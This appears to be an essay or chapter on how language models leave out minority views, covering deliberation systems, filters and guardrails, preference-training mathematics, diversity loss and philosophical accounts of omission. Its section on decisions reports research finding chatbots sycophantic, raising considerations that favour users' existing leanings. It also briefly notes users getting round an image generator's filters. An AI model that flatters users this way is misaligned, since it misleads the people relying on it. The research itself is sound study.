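Unlike the people in these studies, participants in an earlier Google DeepMind experiment had a chance to correct summaries that left out their views. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe building a system called the Habermas Machine and testing it with more than 5,000 people in the UK.

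Participants worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then used these predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which statements to show. The members ranked those statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used the criticisms to produce a new set.

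To measure the influence of the minority, the researchers placed every opinion and every group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated the weight w that best fitted

statement's position = w × average minority position + (1 − w) × average majority position.

On average, the minority made up 29 per cent of a group. Its weight was proportional in the first statements, at 0.29, and rose to 0.36 in the revised ones, probably because the first statement appealed more to the majority and the minority had more to object to. Members preferred the revised statements to the first ones in about two-thirds of cases, so the majority does not seem to have resented the change.

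This is the best evidence that a model can write a group statement without sidelining the minority, but it concerns people's positions and not their reasons. A statement could move towards "disagree" without including any argument from the people who disagreed. Outside raters found that the machine's statements captured the majority's perspective better than human mediators' statements did, but they found no difference in how well the two included the minority's. People's own opinions also moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the initial minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

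A more basic objection is that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's own idea of deliberation, which does not treat consensus as the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes this objection to Volpe. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of their disagreement.

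Groups of five are also very different from a consultation with thousands of people, because a minority in a group of five is one or two people, and each of them can write a criticism that the system will read. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that seeking everyone's approval in a large group could produce short, bland statements. They add that the system is only as fair as its predictions of each person's preferences, which may be less accurate for people who do not usually write in standard English.

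For larger groups, they propose working in stages. A thousand residents would split into 100 tables of ten, each table would agree on a statement, and the system would then look for common ground among the tables. This makes each stage easier to check but could disadvantage scattered minorities. A view held by one resident in ten would have about one supporter at each table. If the tables' statements leave it out, it never reaches the later stages, even though 100 people hold it.

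### Swiss parties and their press releases

The alternative to a machine-written summary is usually a text written by people, which may leave out more. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis from October 2026, compares generated statements with the press releases of six Swiss parties on 12 proposals that the Swiss voted on between 2024 and 2026.

Gudiño-Rosero used votes, speeches and other records from 2003 to 2023 to build simulated versions of 138 members of parliament. For each proposal, a language model drafted a statement on behalf of the party, the simulated members commented on it, and the model revised it, for five rounds. Gudiño-Rosero measured success with the coverage score from OvertonBench, but defined the groups as party factions that had voted alike in parliament and lowered the average rating required from a faction's simulated members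 from 4 to 3.75.

| Party | Proposals on which the generated statement clearly covered more factions than the press release |
|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 |

The generated statements did this with at most 200 tokens, while the press releases had no length limit. But no real members of parliament rated the texts. The simulated members who scored the statements had also given feedback used to improve them, which the press officers did not have. A press release also serves a different purpose, since a party that wants to win a vote may prefer to look united.

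The simulated members were also less reliable for some parties than for others. Gudiño-Rosero compared their ratings of the press releases with ratings that a model produced from the same politicians' speeches on the proposals. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.25 for The Centre and 0.22 for the conservative Swiss People's Party. When he repeated the main comparison with speech-based ratings, the generated statements still did better overall, but for the Liberals they did better on only three of seven proposals.

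Better coverage can also make disagreement harder to see. The Centre's press release on a proposed climate fund focused on the cost and existing climate spending. The generated statement added worries about centralisation and pressure on the cantons, but it presented all of them as what "we" think. A member with one of those worries might feel represented, but a voter could not tell who in the party held it or how many others agreed. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that future statements give the party's recommendation and then list the points on which its members disagree, and that researchers test whether coverage remains as good in that format.

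## How minority views are lost in training and use

The hospital's summary left out ten opinions that the chatbot had just received. When the dying man's daughter asks her question, the model has no such list, only what training left in its parameters, so a view can be lost during training, long before she asks. Researchers have shown experimentally that later stages of training narrow the range of a model's outputs. They have mostly inferred how the earlier stages affect its answers.

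### What people write down

A model can learn a view only from text that expresses it, and the amount of that text depends on more than how many people hold the view. A family that learned its duties to the dying from a grandmother or a sermon may never have written about them online, while one columnist may have argued for comfort care dozens of times. People also write about groups they don't belong to. If sighted people wrote most of the text about people with impaired vision, that could explain why the models tested by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson sounded like outsiders, but the researchers did not trace the models' answers to training text.

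Developers choose which text to train a model on, and Ziems and colleagues note that the developers' values can influence this choice through how they define "quality".

In OpinionQA, the answers of all nine models poorly matched those of people aged 65 and over, including the models not trained on human feedback. This may be because older people write less of the web, but Santurkar and colleagues compared the models' answers with surveys and did not examine the training text. A direct test would be to train two models on collections of text that differ only in how often a view appears.

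### What filters remove

Before training, developers usually run filters over the text to remove hate speech, pornography and other unwanted material. Once a chatbot is in use, separate models called guardrails can check requests and answers and block some of them. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) audited four filters and three guardrails by running them on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two of the filters are word lists, Hatebase for slurs and the Shutterstock list for sexual vocabulary. The other two, Dolma and HateBERT, are classifiers trained to recognise toxic or abusive text.

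The table gives the percentage of sentences mentioning each group that a system flagged.

| Group mentioned | Shutterstock list (filter) | Llama Guard (guardrail) | MD-Judge (guardrail) | Qwen3Guard (guardrail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
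| Western Europeans | 46.4 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
| Central Americans | 99.3 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

The other three filters don't show this pattern. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and it flagged 15.1 per cent of Western European mentions but only 0.2 per cent of Central American ones. The study's figures therefore don't fully support its conclusion that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups.

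These rates also do not apply to ordinary web text, because the sample is unusual. Stranisci and colleagues describe it as sentences that at least one filter had flagged, which would exclude every sentence about transgender people that passed all four. That description cannot be quite right, because the four filters' rates would then add up to at least 100 per cent for each group, and for cisgender people they add up to about 77. Each guardrail flagged between 1.5 and 4.2 per cent of the sentences that no filter had flagged.

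Some of the gaps may come from what the sentences were about. Several of the study's examples advertise escorts or webcam sites. If such advertisements mention women or Central Americans more often than other groups, even an accurate filter would flag a larger share of the sentences that mention them.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of those the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of those the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept was a reviewer's praise for a Black drag queen character. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed about them, so these percentages probably overstate how often the systems are wrong about flagged text in general. The students disagreed with each other on 15 per cent of their decisions.

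Most of this evidence concerns who the text mentions, not which views it expresses. The exception is 54 sentences that the students wanted to keep because each expressed a political viewpoint. One accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners as voters. None of the filters flagged it, but all three guardrails did, and one student wrote that removing it would mean "loss of some political points of view". The sentence also makes a factual accusation, so a developer could have good reason to stop a chatbot from repeating it. But a guardrail that blocks any discussion of the sentence also blocks discussion of the concern about immigration behind it.

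Stranisci and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered text, so the effect on answers is their inference. In an older experiment, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used four methods to make GPT-2 less toxic and then measured its perplexity, which rises when a model assigns lower probabilities to a text. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before this detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. Another method, at full strength, raised that ratio to almost 400.

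The cause was the examples of toxic text that all four methods used. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English had often labelled it toxic. Much real abuse also mentions minority groups, so the mention of a group became a sign of toxicity in itself. GPT-2 is long obsolete, and the experiment tested dialect and identity words, not opinions. But it shows that trying to remove abuse can make a model worse at handling the language of the people being abused.

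### How preference training enlarges a majority

Seth and colleagues conjectured that a "winner-take-all" tendency explains the stories about General castes in India. The mathematics of preference training shows one way such a tendency can arise.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The model gives A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, and 60 per cent of raters prefer A. Developers commonly turn the raters' choices into a reward, a single number r for each answer, by assuming that

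share of raters who prefer A = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The difference in reward is therefore r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

Training then makes the average reward as high as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty stops the model from chasing reward with strange or garbled text. A small penalty weight lets it move further. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the standard solution, which they credit to Rafailov and colleagues:

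new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / penalty weight).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the new probabilities must still add up to 1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of A against B become

(0.6/0.4) × e^(ln 1.5 / 0.1) = 1.5 × 1.5^10 ≈ 86.5.

So the model now gives answer A 86.5/87.5 = 98.9 per cent of the time. Although 40 per cent of raters preferred B, only about one answer in ninety expresses it. The next table shows how often the trained model gives answer A for different penalty weights and starting points, with 60 per cent of raters still preferring A.

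| Penalty weight | Model starts with A at 60% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 88% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 98.9% | 98.3% | 97.5% |

Without any penalty, a majority of 51 per cent would be enough to bring the probability of answer A to 100 per cent. The model's starting probabilities hardly matter at a penalty weight of 0.1, but they matter a great deal at a weight of 1, where the model reproduces the raters' split only if it starts by giving both answers equal probability. Xiao and colleagues point out that real models rarely do. When they sampled pairs of answers from Llama 2, it usually gave one of the two nearly all the probability, perhaps because longer answers have much lower probabilities.

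The loss is much greater for views held by small minorities. Of the hundred people who considered the father's case, 70 said "stop" and 10 said "continue". If the model started with those proportions and raters preferred "stop" to "continue" by seven to one, then with a weight of 0.1 it would give "continue" in about one answer in two billion.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same solution to explain a popular method that trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

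### What the calculation assumes

The formula describes the best possible result of training, which a real model may not reach. It also assumes that the reward matches the raters' split exactly. Using a single reward for everyone also obscures how the raters disagreed. Six raters who firmly prefer A and four who firmly prefer B produce the same data as ten raters who have no strong view and pick A 60 per cent of the time. Only the first group includes people whose view the model leaves out.

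The example also allows only one-sided answers. If most raters prefer an answer that explains both A and B, the same formula will make the model give that answer almost every time.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested part of this reasoning in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026). They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on everyday choices between two values, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The simulated raters were either unanimous or split 75 to 25 or 55 to 45. With the smallest penalty, the model favoured the majority's value on 92 per cent of new questions after unanimous ratings and 93 per cent after the 75–25 split, so the minority's quarter of the ratings had almost no effect. After the 55–45 split, the figure was 70 per cent.

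The effects didn't match the sizes the formula predicts, though. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the model favoured the chosen value on only 57 per cent of questions, even with unanimous raters. One reason is that the typical reward differences were only 0.03 to 0.26, whereas a 75–25 split should give a difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. The split was also artificial, because the researchers reversed the preference on a random quarter of the questions instead of having several people disagree about the same question. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the calculation, but the 98.9 per cent is an illustration, not a measurement of any chatbot.

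Dierking and colleagues also trained the model on examples that all favoured one value, then tested whether it could still express the other on request. Before this training, it followed instructions to take either side on 88 per cent of multiple-choice questions, and afterwards on 0.9 per cent. The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. When asked to argue for the value it had been trained against, it still favoured that value, but its average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale.

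This loss was reversible. After some practice at identifying which answer expressed which value, the model followed both instructions on 95 per cent of questions, while its default answer still favoured the trained side on 90 per cent. Training had made the other value hard to elicit but had not removed it. Companies don't train chatbots on one value at a time, so the losses in real products may be much smaller.

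Changing what training maximises can also keep more variety. Xiao and colleagues largely replaced the penalty with a term that rewards variety. The gap between the model's choices and the raters' preferences, as estimated by the reward model, shrank by 29 per cent for one model and 41 per cent for another. Their first version made one model write near-gibberish, so they limited the term to answers that the starting model gave a reasonable probability. Views that the starting model hardly ever expresses might therefore not benefit. Dierking and colleagues train towards proportions that the developer chooses, and others propose training for the worst-off group of raters.

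### Losses before preference training

The variety of a model's answers can fall sharply before any rater compares two answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety at each stage of post-training in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Across 15 tasks, they generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

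One version, Think, learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. This stage removed 62 per cent of the variety, and preference training removed only another 4. A second version, Instruct, learned from examples from a wider mix of sources, losing 38 per cent at that stage and 23 per cent in preference training. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety. Another group of models skipped both stages, learned only from automatic rewards and kept 93 per cent.

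Think's loss was especially large, at 78 per cent, on questions from PRISM, which also supplied most of the OvertonBench questions. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the two teacher models, whose answers could not cover the range of perspectives. That explanation is plausible but not fully proven, because Think and Instruct differed in several ways and Instruct was trained starting from a copy of Think. Karouzos and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues, in which rare content gradually disappeared as models trained on the output of earlier models.

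Less variety in a model's outputs doesn't always mean fewer views. On one set of programming problems, more than 60 per cent of the loss in variety came from the model no longer writing incorrect programs. On a test of following instructions, however, 83 per cent of the loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers. Contested questions have no list of correct answers, so nobody can separate lost errors from lost views in this way.

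### Longer answers with more views

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) provides the best evidence that training can help minority views. It compares Llama 2 before and after alignment training, which includes preference training, on 434 short controversial questions and 50 open ones. Each model answered every question five times.

Before this training, most answers to the controversial questions argued either "yes" or "no", and the five answers often disagreed. Afterwards, far more answers presented both sides, and all five were usually alike. The average answer grew from 37 words to 412. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the model had become less distributional and more Overton pluralistic.

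Lake and colleagues also checked whether the trained model had lost useful content. On the open questions, they tested whether its answer covered the information in each of the original model's answers. The information it left out was usually unhelpful. They conclude that most of the apparent loss of variety comes from removing poor content and merging good content into longer answers. The health test by Shetty and colleagues is consistent with this, since alignment training raised the share of values that a single answer covered.

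Merging views into one standard answer is an improvement for the undecided daughter, who asks once, and it helps the views it includes. But it removes the other views for everyone who asks. If the trained model always explains "stop" and "wait", it never gives the religious reason, which a model that chose views in proportion would occasionally give.

The study cannot show how often that happens. Its stance test had only two sides, so an answer could count as "both" and still omit a third view or an unusual reason. GPT-4 judged which content was helpful, and it may have scored rare views lower because they were unusual. Llama 2 was also a small model from 2023. OvertonBench tested newer models with human judges and still found poor coverage, which suggests that long answers still leave out a great deal.

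### Temperature

After training, the developer or user can still change how the software picks each token. The temperature T changes the probabilities as follows:

new probability of a token ∝ (old probability)^(1/T).

At a temperature of T = 1, sampling leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.5, a split of 60 to 40 between two tokens becomes 69 to 31, and as T approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 100%. Preference training in the worked example raised the odds of 1.5 to the eleventh power, as a temperature of 1/11 would.

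In principle, a high temperature could undo this. Returning the example from 98.9 to 60 per cent would require a temperature of 11, but the software applies the same temperature to every token, so the text would be nonsense. The calculation is exact only when a single token determines the view, as in a multiple-choice test. In a longer answer, different first words may lead to the same opinion.

Experiments with moderate temperatures have had mixed results. A higher temperature clearly helped in the fan-fiction study by Yang and colleagues, but *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) found that raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 had almost no effect on opinions. Stories can vary in plot and setting, which may explain some of the difference.

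### Refusals and prompts

Even if a model learns a minority view in training, users may not see it if the chatbot refuses to discuss the subject. Xu and colleagues give the example of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that, according to a 2018 news report, would talk about Christianity but not Islam.

Evidence about current chatbots is less direct. The guardrails in Stranisci and colleagues' 2026 audit flagged more sentences about transgender people than about cisgender people, so a chatbot that relies on them might refuse more questions from transgender users. But the audit tested sentences from the web, not users' questions, and did not cover religion, so it is still an inference that today's chatbots refuse minorities more often.

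A model can agree with a user who has taken a side, and the role a prompt assigns it can also narrow or widen the range of opinions it gives. In July 2026, Yao compared 19 set-ups on seven chat models, using 100 open questions from real users. Software extracted the separate opinions from the answers and measured how far apart they were in meaning.

Telling the models to consider diverse perspectives made almost no difference to the variety of their outputs. Giving them one-sentence roles, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", increased variety about two and a half times as much as the best of the simple alternatives. Adding age, race and other details to the role did not reliably help, and on three models it reduced variety. This may be because a fuller description leads the model towards a stereotype.

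The instruction failed in Yao's test, which pooled 20 answers, but a similar request slightly raised coverage in the health test by Shetty and colleagues, which measured single answers. These results seem to conflict, but an instruction can put more views into each answer without adding any new ones to the pool.

Yao also compared a three-round interview with a group discussion among five simulated people. After allowing for chance, about half the kinds of opinion that appeared in one were missing from the other, so each set-up left out many opinions the models could produce. But someone had to supply the 20 roles or arrange the discussion, and the daughter who types one question does neither. Yao's measure also gives credit for any opinion that is far from the others, even if it is implausible or no real people hold it.

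## Why omission is a harm distinct from overt bias

If the dying man's daughter gets the second invented answer, a developer who checks it for overt bias will find nothing to delete. Overt bias is content that is itself derogatory, stereotyping or openly unequal in its treatment of a group. The answer has none, and its only possible fault is that it gives no religious reason for keeping the tube. Here are three more invented replies that do give the reason and then go wrong in what they add:

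- "Some families believe that life belongs to God and that they owe a dying person food and water. That is superstition, and your father shouldn't have to suffer for it."
- "Some families believe that life belongs to God and that they owe a dying person food and water. If yours is Muslim, the men will want to decide this without you."
- "Some families believe that life belongs to God and that they owe a dying person food and water. The kindest thing, though, is almost always to let go."

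The reply about superstition is derogatory, and the reply about Muslim men states a stereotype. The reply about letting go favours one side, which would be slant if the question were political. All three would score higher on coverage than the polite answer.

### How omission differs from derogation, stereotyping and slant

| | What the text contains | Can one answer reveal it? | Can the people affected notice? | What would cure it |
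|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derogation | An insult or a demeaning claim | Yes | Yes, if they read it | Deleting or rewriting the sentence |
| Stereotyping | A generalisation about a group, or a character who fits one | Yes for a stated generalisation, no for a pattern across stories | Often, but a pattern is hard to see from a few answers | Dropping the generalisation or varying the roles |
| Slant | Wording, emphasis or selection that favours one side | Often | People on the other side usually can | Treating the sides more evenly |
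| Omission | Possibly nothing objectionable | Only to a reader who knows what is missing | Holders of the view may, but undecided readers usually can't | Adding the view and its reasons |

Omission and overt bias overlap. Leaving out one side's best argument is a common way to slant an answer. Shieh and colleagues found both problems in model-written stories, with too few minority characters in stories about equals and too many in the weaker role in stories about unequal power.

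*Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) gives a real example of omission without derogation. A user asked ChatGPT to name some famous soccer stars, and it listed Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo, Neymar and others, all men. The user then asked how it had chosen the names and what its general knowledge might leave out. ChatGPT mentioned recent events, niche subjects and unpublished information, but not women. Most readers can spot this gap because they know that women play soccer. An undecided daughter who has never heard of a religious duty to feed the dying lacks the knowledge to spot its omission, and follow-up questions like these might not help her.

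Slant and omission also need different tests. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) judges neutrality by whether people on opposing sides approve of an answer to a similar degree. It notes that adding one group's perspective can lower another group's approval, whereas the addition raises a coverage score. An answer could get equal approval from two opposing sides and still leave out a third view. This fits the finding that less slanted models tended to cover fewer views, though that comparison involved only seven models.

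### Why deleting offensive sentences can make omission worse

Suppose a reply mentions a religious duty but calls the belief behind it superstition. A filter that removes the reply because of the insult also removes the mention of the duty. The same can happen in training. When researchers made GPT-2 less toxic, it became worse at handling harmless text with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

Chien and Danks object more generally to the idea that developers can fix harmful content by removing it. Changing a criminal in a story from a man to a woman does not remove the association between men and crime or make the woman a realistic character. They suggest remedies that add text instead, either showing users several candidate answers or including stories told from the perspective of people who have been silenced. Deleting the sentence about superstition is still right because it is derogatory,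 but the answer will be incomplete if the developer does nothing else.

### The argument that omission does harm

None of this shows that omission is harmful, only that it would be a different kind of harm. The case for harm runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn from models which positions exist on a question and how common they are.
2. When a model leaves out a view, its users become less likely to think of that view or to take it seriously.
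3. The loss falls mainly on people who already get little hearing.
4. Other sources do not make up for it.
5. So the omission wrongs those people, or damages public reasoning, or both.

Omission can damage public reasoning regardless of whose view is left out. If millions of people stop hearing a good argument, they reason worse, whether the argument came from a refugee or a billionaire.

### What people learn from models

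Conversations with models change opinions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) covers 4,088 conversations between people and six models about 65 policy questions. About 44 per cent of the participants said that the conversation had changed their views, both on US political issues and on rules for AI. The average changes were associated with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which ordinary people discuss an issue at length before giving their opinions. This is mildly reassuring, since many political scientists consider such polls a good way to form opinions. But we cannot tell from the average change on each question what happened to a rare view.

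*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that people gave up their own stance for the AI's opposing one in 21.0 per cent of all cases. In 19.3 per cent of cases, though, people moved away from the AI's stance, so the 21.0 per cent probably includes some cases in which people were wavering rather than persuaded.

These studies measured whether people adopted a position, not whether they learned that it exists. An experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, comes closer to measuring what people think others believe. In March 2026, they gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For about two-thirds of the decisions, they then chatted with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o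 for a few minutes before making a final choice. They also guessed how other participants had chosen, with a bonus for accuracy.

After chatting, people who had initially leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together, but this does not measure what they thought others believed. Even if their guesses about others changed too, the chatbot may not have taught them anything about other people, because people tend to assume that others are like them. Most of the decisions were also economic. Asking people to list the positions they knew of before and after a conversation would test the claim directly, but neither this experiment nor the opinion studies did so.

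### What happens to a view that models leave out

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results about four publicly debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that emphasised benefits, some had one that emphasised harms, and some had none. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about benefits became more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and those who read about harms became less favourable by 0.27. A shift of 0.25 would move an average person to about the 60th percentile of the group that saw no summary.

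The summaries about harms also reduced people's support for related policies and their intention to act, while those about benefits had no clear effect on either. People who knew less about a topic responded more to the summaries about benefits, as the argument predicts, but this did not hold for the summaries about harms.

Each of these one-sided summaries played down considerations that the other stressed, but the experiment had no balanced summary for comparison. People who read about benefits may have changed their views because of the benefits they read about, the harms they did not read about, or both. The experiment therefore shows that a summary's stance matters but does not isolate the effect of omission.

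Conlon and Schwardmann did not set out to study omission, but their results are better evidence on this point. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's existing leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that favoured the user's side. Users still moved towards the other side, and they moved further when a larger share of the chatbot's arguments opposed their leaning. A second version was instructed to make users feel confident in their leaning, which widened the gap to 59 points. Users of that version moved less, though they did not end up further apart than people who had not chatted.

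When a chatbot raised fewer opposing considerations, those considerations seem to have had less influence. The second version was also more flattering and agreeable, though, which may explain part of the difference. The ordinary chatbot had only tilted its advice, and nearly four in ten of its considerations still went against the user, apparently enough to change some decisions.

Complete omission may need to be treated separately from slant because readers can sometimes allow for a slant they expect, but doing so doesn't show them what was left out. A reader who discounts a chatbot's enthusiasm for comfort care, for example, still won't learn of a religious reason that it never mentioned. Conlon and Schwardmann propose that experienced users expect flattery and allow for it, and people who used AI at least weekly did move more towards the other side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs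 Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with GPT-4.1, which argued for the view of most economists. It was less persuasive when participants were given hints that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

Even allowing for a model's slant is difficult, because the slant can vary by topic. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a model can be liberal on average and conservative on a particular topic. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) gives the example of a model that leans right on immigration and left on reproductive rights. It also argues that small choices about which facts and perspectives to present can add up to considerable influence, which it calls "manufactured consensus". That seems plausible, but an experiment with one conversation per question cannot test it.

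Researchers could run a simple, direct test of omission by giving one group an answer that explains all three views about the feeding tube, and another group an equally long answer without the religious view. They could then ask both groups what reasons a sensible family might have for continuing tube feeding, how many people hold each view, and how they would regard a relative who held the religious one. They would also need to repeat the questions some weeks later, since the omission might matter most when a reader meets someone who holds the missing view.

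### Who bears the loss

The evidence that models omit many views is stronger than the evidence that they omit more of the views of marginalised groups. OvertonBench showed that even large majorities often felt unrepresented. Summaries of public debates represented rare opinions slightly less well than common ones, but someone with a rare opinion may have plenty of influence. The clearest gaps are in how often certain groups appear in stories, such as Muslims in Odisha or characters with non-binary pronouns, and those counts do not measure opinions.

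When an answer leaves out the religious reason, nurses and relatives may have a poorer understanding of the families who hold it. The daughter also loses something, because she has one fewer reason to consider, and she may not belong to any minority. Reliance on chatbots could make her loss greater. Black, Hispanic and Asian adults in the United States are more likely than white adults to use chatbots for health, and some people turn to them because they cannot reach or afford a professional. But heavier use by a group does not mean that the answers omit that group's views.

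Someone who claims that an omission hurts people who are already rarely heard therefore needs to identify the people, the omitted view and the earlier neglect in each case.

### Whether other sources fill the gap

A chatbot is rarely anyone's only source. A daughter in a Catholic family can ask a priest, a hospital chaplain or her brother, or search the web. If she does, one incomplete answer may not harm her.

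Some evidence suggests that people don't always look further when they could. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a finding that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links below it. People who ask a chatbot about a health problem because they feel uncomfortable talking about it may not ask a priest or a brother. Asking another chatbot helps only if it answers differently, and in one test the main models took the same side on about a fifth of the issues.

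Chatbots could also be unusually good at introducing people to unfamiliar views. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites research in which people saw chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, and so resisted opposing views less. Preliminary evidence suggests that hearing such views from a chatbot can reduce hostility towards other groups. If so, a woman who would argue with her devout brother might listen to his reasons from a chatbot, but she loses that opportunity if the chatbot's answer leaves them out.

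Other sources are most likely to fail to supply an omitted view when the subject is private, the reader knows little about it, and different chatbots leave out the same view. A question about a dying father may meet all three conditions. A question about gun control in the United States probably meets only the third, because Americans often hear both sides.

### Mill on hearing the other side

Even if all these claims hold, they do not explain why the loss is a wrong. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) offers an explanation that does not depend on anyone's social position. A silenced opinion may be true. If it is mostly false, it may still contain part of the truth that the accepted opinion lacks. If it is wholly false, people who never have to answer it come to hold the accepted opinion as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it. For Mill, the people who disagree with a silenced opinion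 lose even more than those who hold it.

On this account, the daughter who wants to stop the tube has the most to gain from hearing the religious reason. She might change her mind, stop for better reasons, or find a way to explain the decision to her brother. Mill adds that people should hear opposing arguments from those who "defend them in earnest", not only from teachers who present them with a refutation. That would rule out the reply "Some religious families find it very hard to let go", which describes the believers without giving their argument.

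In *Pressing Matters*, Ramsoomair (2025) similarly argues that language models smooth over disagreement, which reduces what the philosopher José Medina calls "epistemic friction", the productive tension between conflicting views. Unlike Mill, she gives special weight to marginalised people. They have to understand both the dominant view of society and their own experience, so they are well placed to notice where the two do not match. The outputs of a model trained mostly on the dominant view are unlikely to reveal these mismatches. Ramsoomair claims only that marginalised people's position can help them see what others miss, not that it makes them automatically right.

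Mill, however, was writing against suppression by law and social pressure, and nobody has suppressed the Catholic view of dying. A columnist who argues for comfort care without mentioning religion silences no one. Chatbots are somewhat different because a few systems answer a very large part of the public. ChatGPT alone had a billion weekly users by 2026. This makes Mill's worry about a public that hears one side more relevant, but his argument still supports a duty to keep views in circulation and does not settle how much space each should get in an answer.

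### Epistemic injustice

Mill's argument is mainly about what everyone loses. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two kinds of wrong done to particular people when others fail to treat them properly as people who know things.

Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word less credit than it deserves, as when a doctor dismisses a woman's account of her pain because she is a woman. Fricker includes cases in which prejudice keeps a person from being asked at all. For example, survey researchers assumed that women voted like their husbands and did not ask them.

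Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, because society lacks the concepts. In the standard example, women who suffered sexual harassment before the term existed struggled to say what was wrong with it. The concepts were missing because the people who needed them had too little part in creating society's shared concepts.

Neither kind of injustice fits the second invented answer neatly. The daughter's brother gave no testimony that the chatbot could have discounted. A developer might have committed an injustice earlier by never recruiting devout Muslims to rate answers, but only if the reason was prejudice, and it may have been cost or convenience. The relevant concepts also exist. Catholic moral theology has for centuries distinguished ordinary means of keeping someone alive, which a person must accept, from extraordinary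 means, which a person may refuse. A sister who feels uneasy about stopping the tube and cannot say why might find those terms useful, but the answer did not mention them.

Philosophers have therefore adapted Fricker's account to models. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, distinguish four forms:

| Form | What happens | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
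| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model repeats prejudiced claims from its training text and makes people less likely to believe a group | On request, ChatGPT repeated the lie that parents bereaved by the 2018 Parkland school shooting were paid actors |
| Manipulative testimonial injustice | People use a model to fabricate material that discredits others | Users of the 4chan forum got round an image generator's filters to make racist propaganda |
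| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model misportrays experiences that it cannot interpret properly | Midjourney gave Native Americans and feudal Japanese warriors broad American smiles |
| Hermeneutical access injustice | People get worse information because of who they are | Asked about airstrikes on alleged Kurdish militants, GPT-3.5 gave lower average death tolls in Turkish than in Northern Kurdish |

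The examples of testimonial injustice contain lies or hatred, so a check for accuracy or overt bias could catch them. The death tolls are more like an omission. A Turkish reader would find nothing odd about a single answer, and the pattern appeared only when researchers compared answers in two languages. Kay and colleagues also use amplification to cover models' tendency to repeat voices that are common online and lose the rest, which is closest to the feeding tube case. They therefore spread omission across their categories instead of giving it a separate one.

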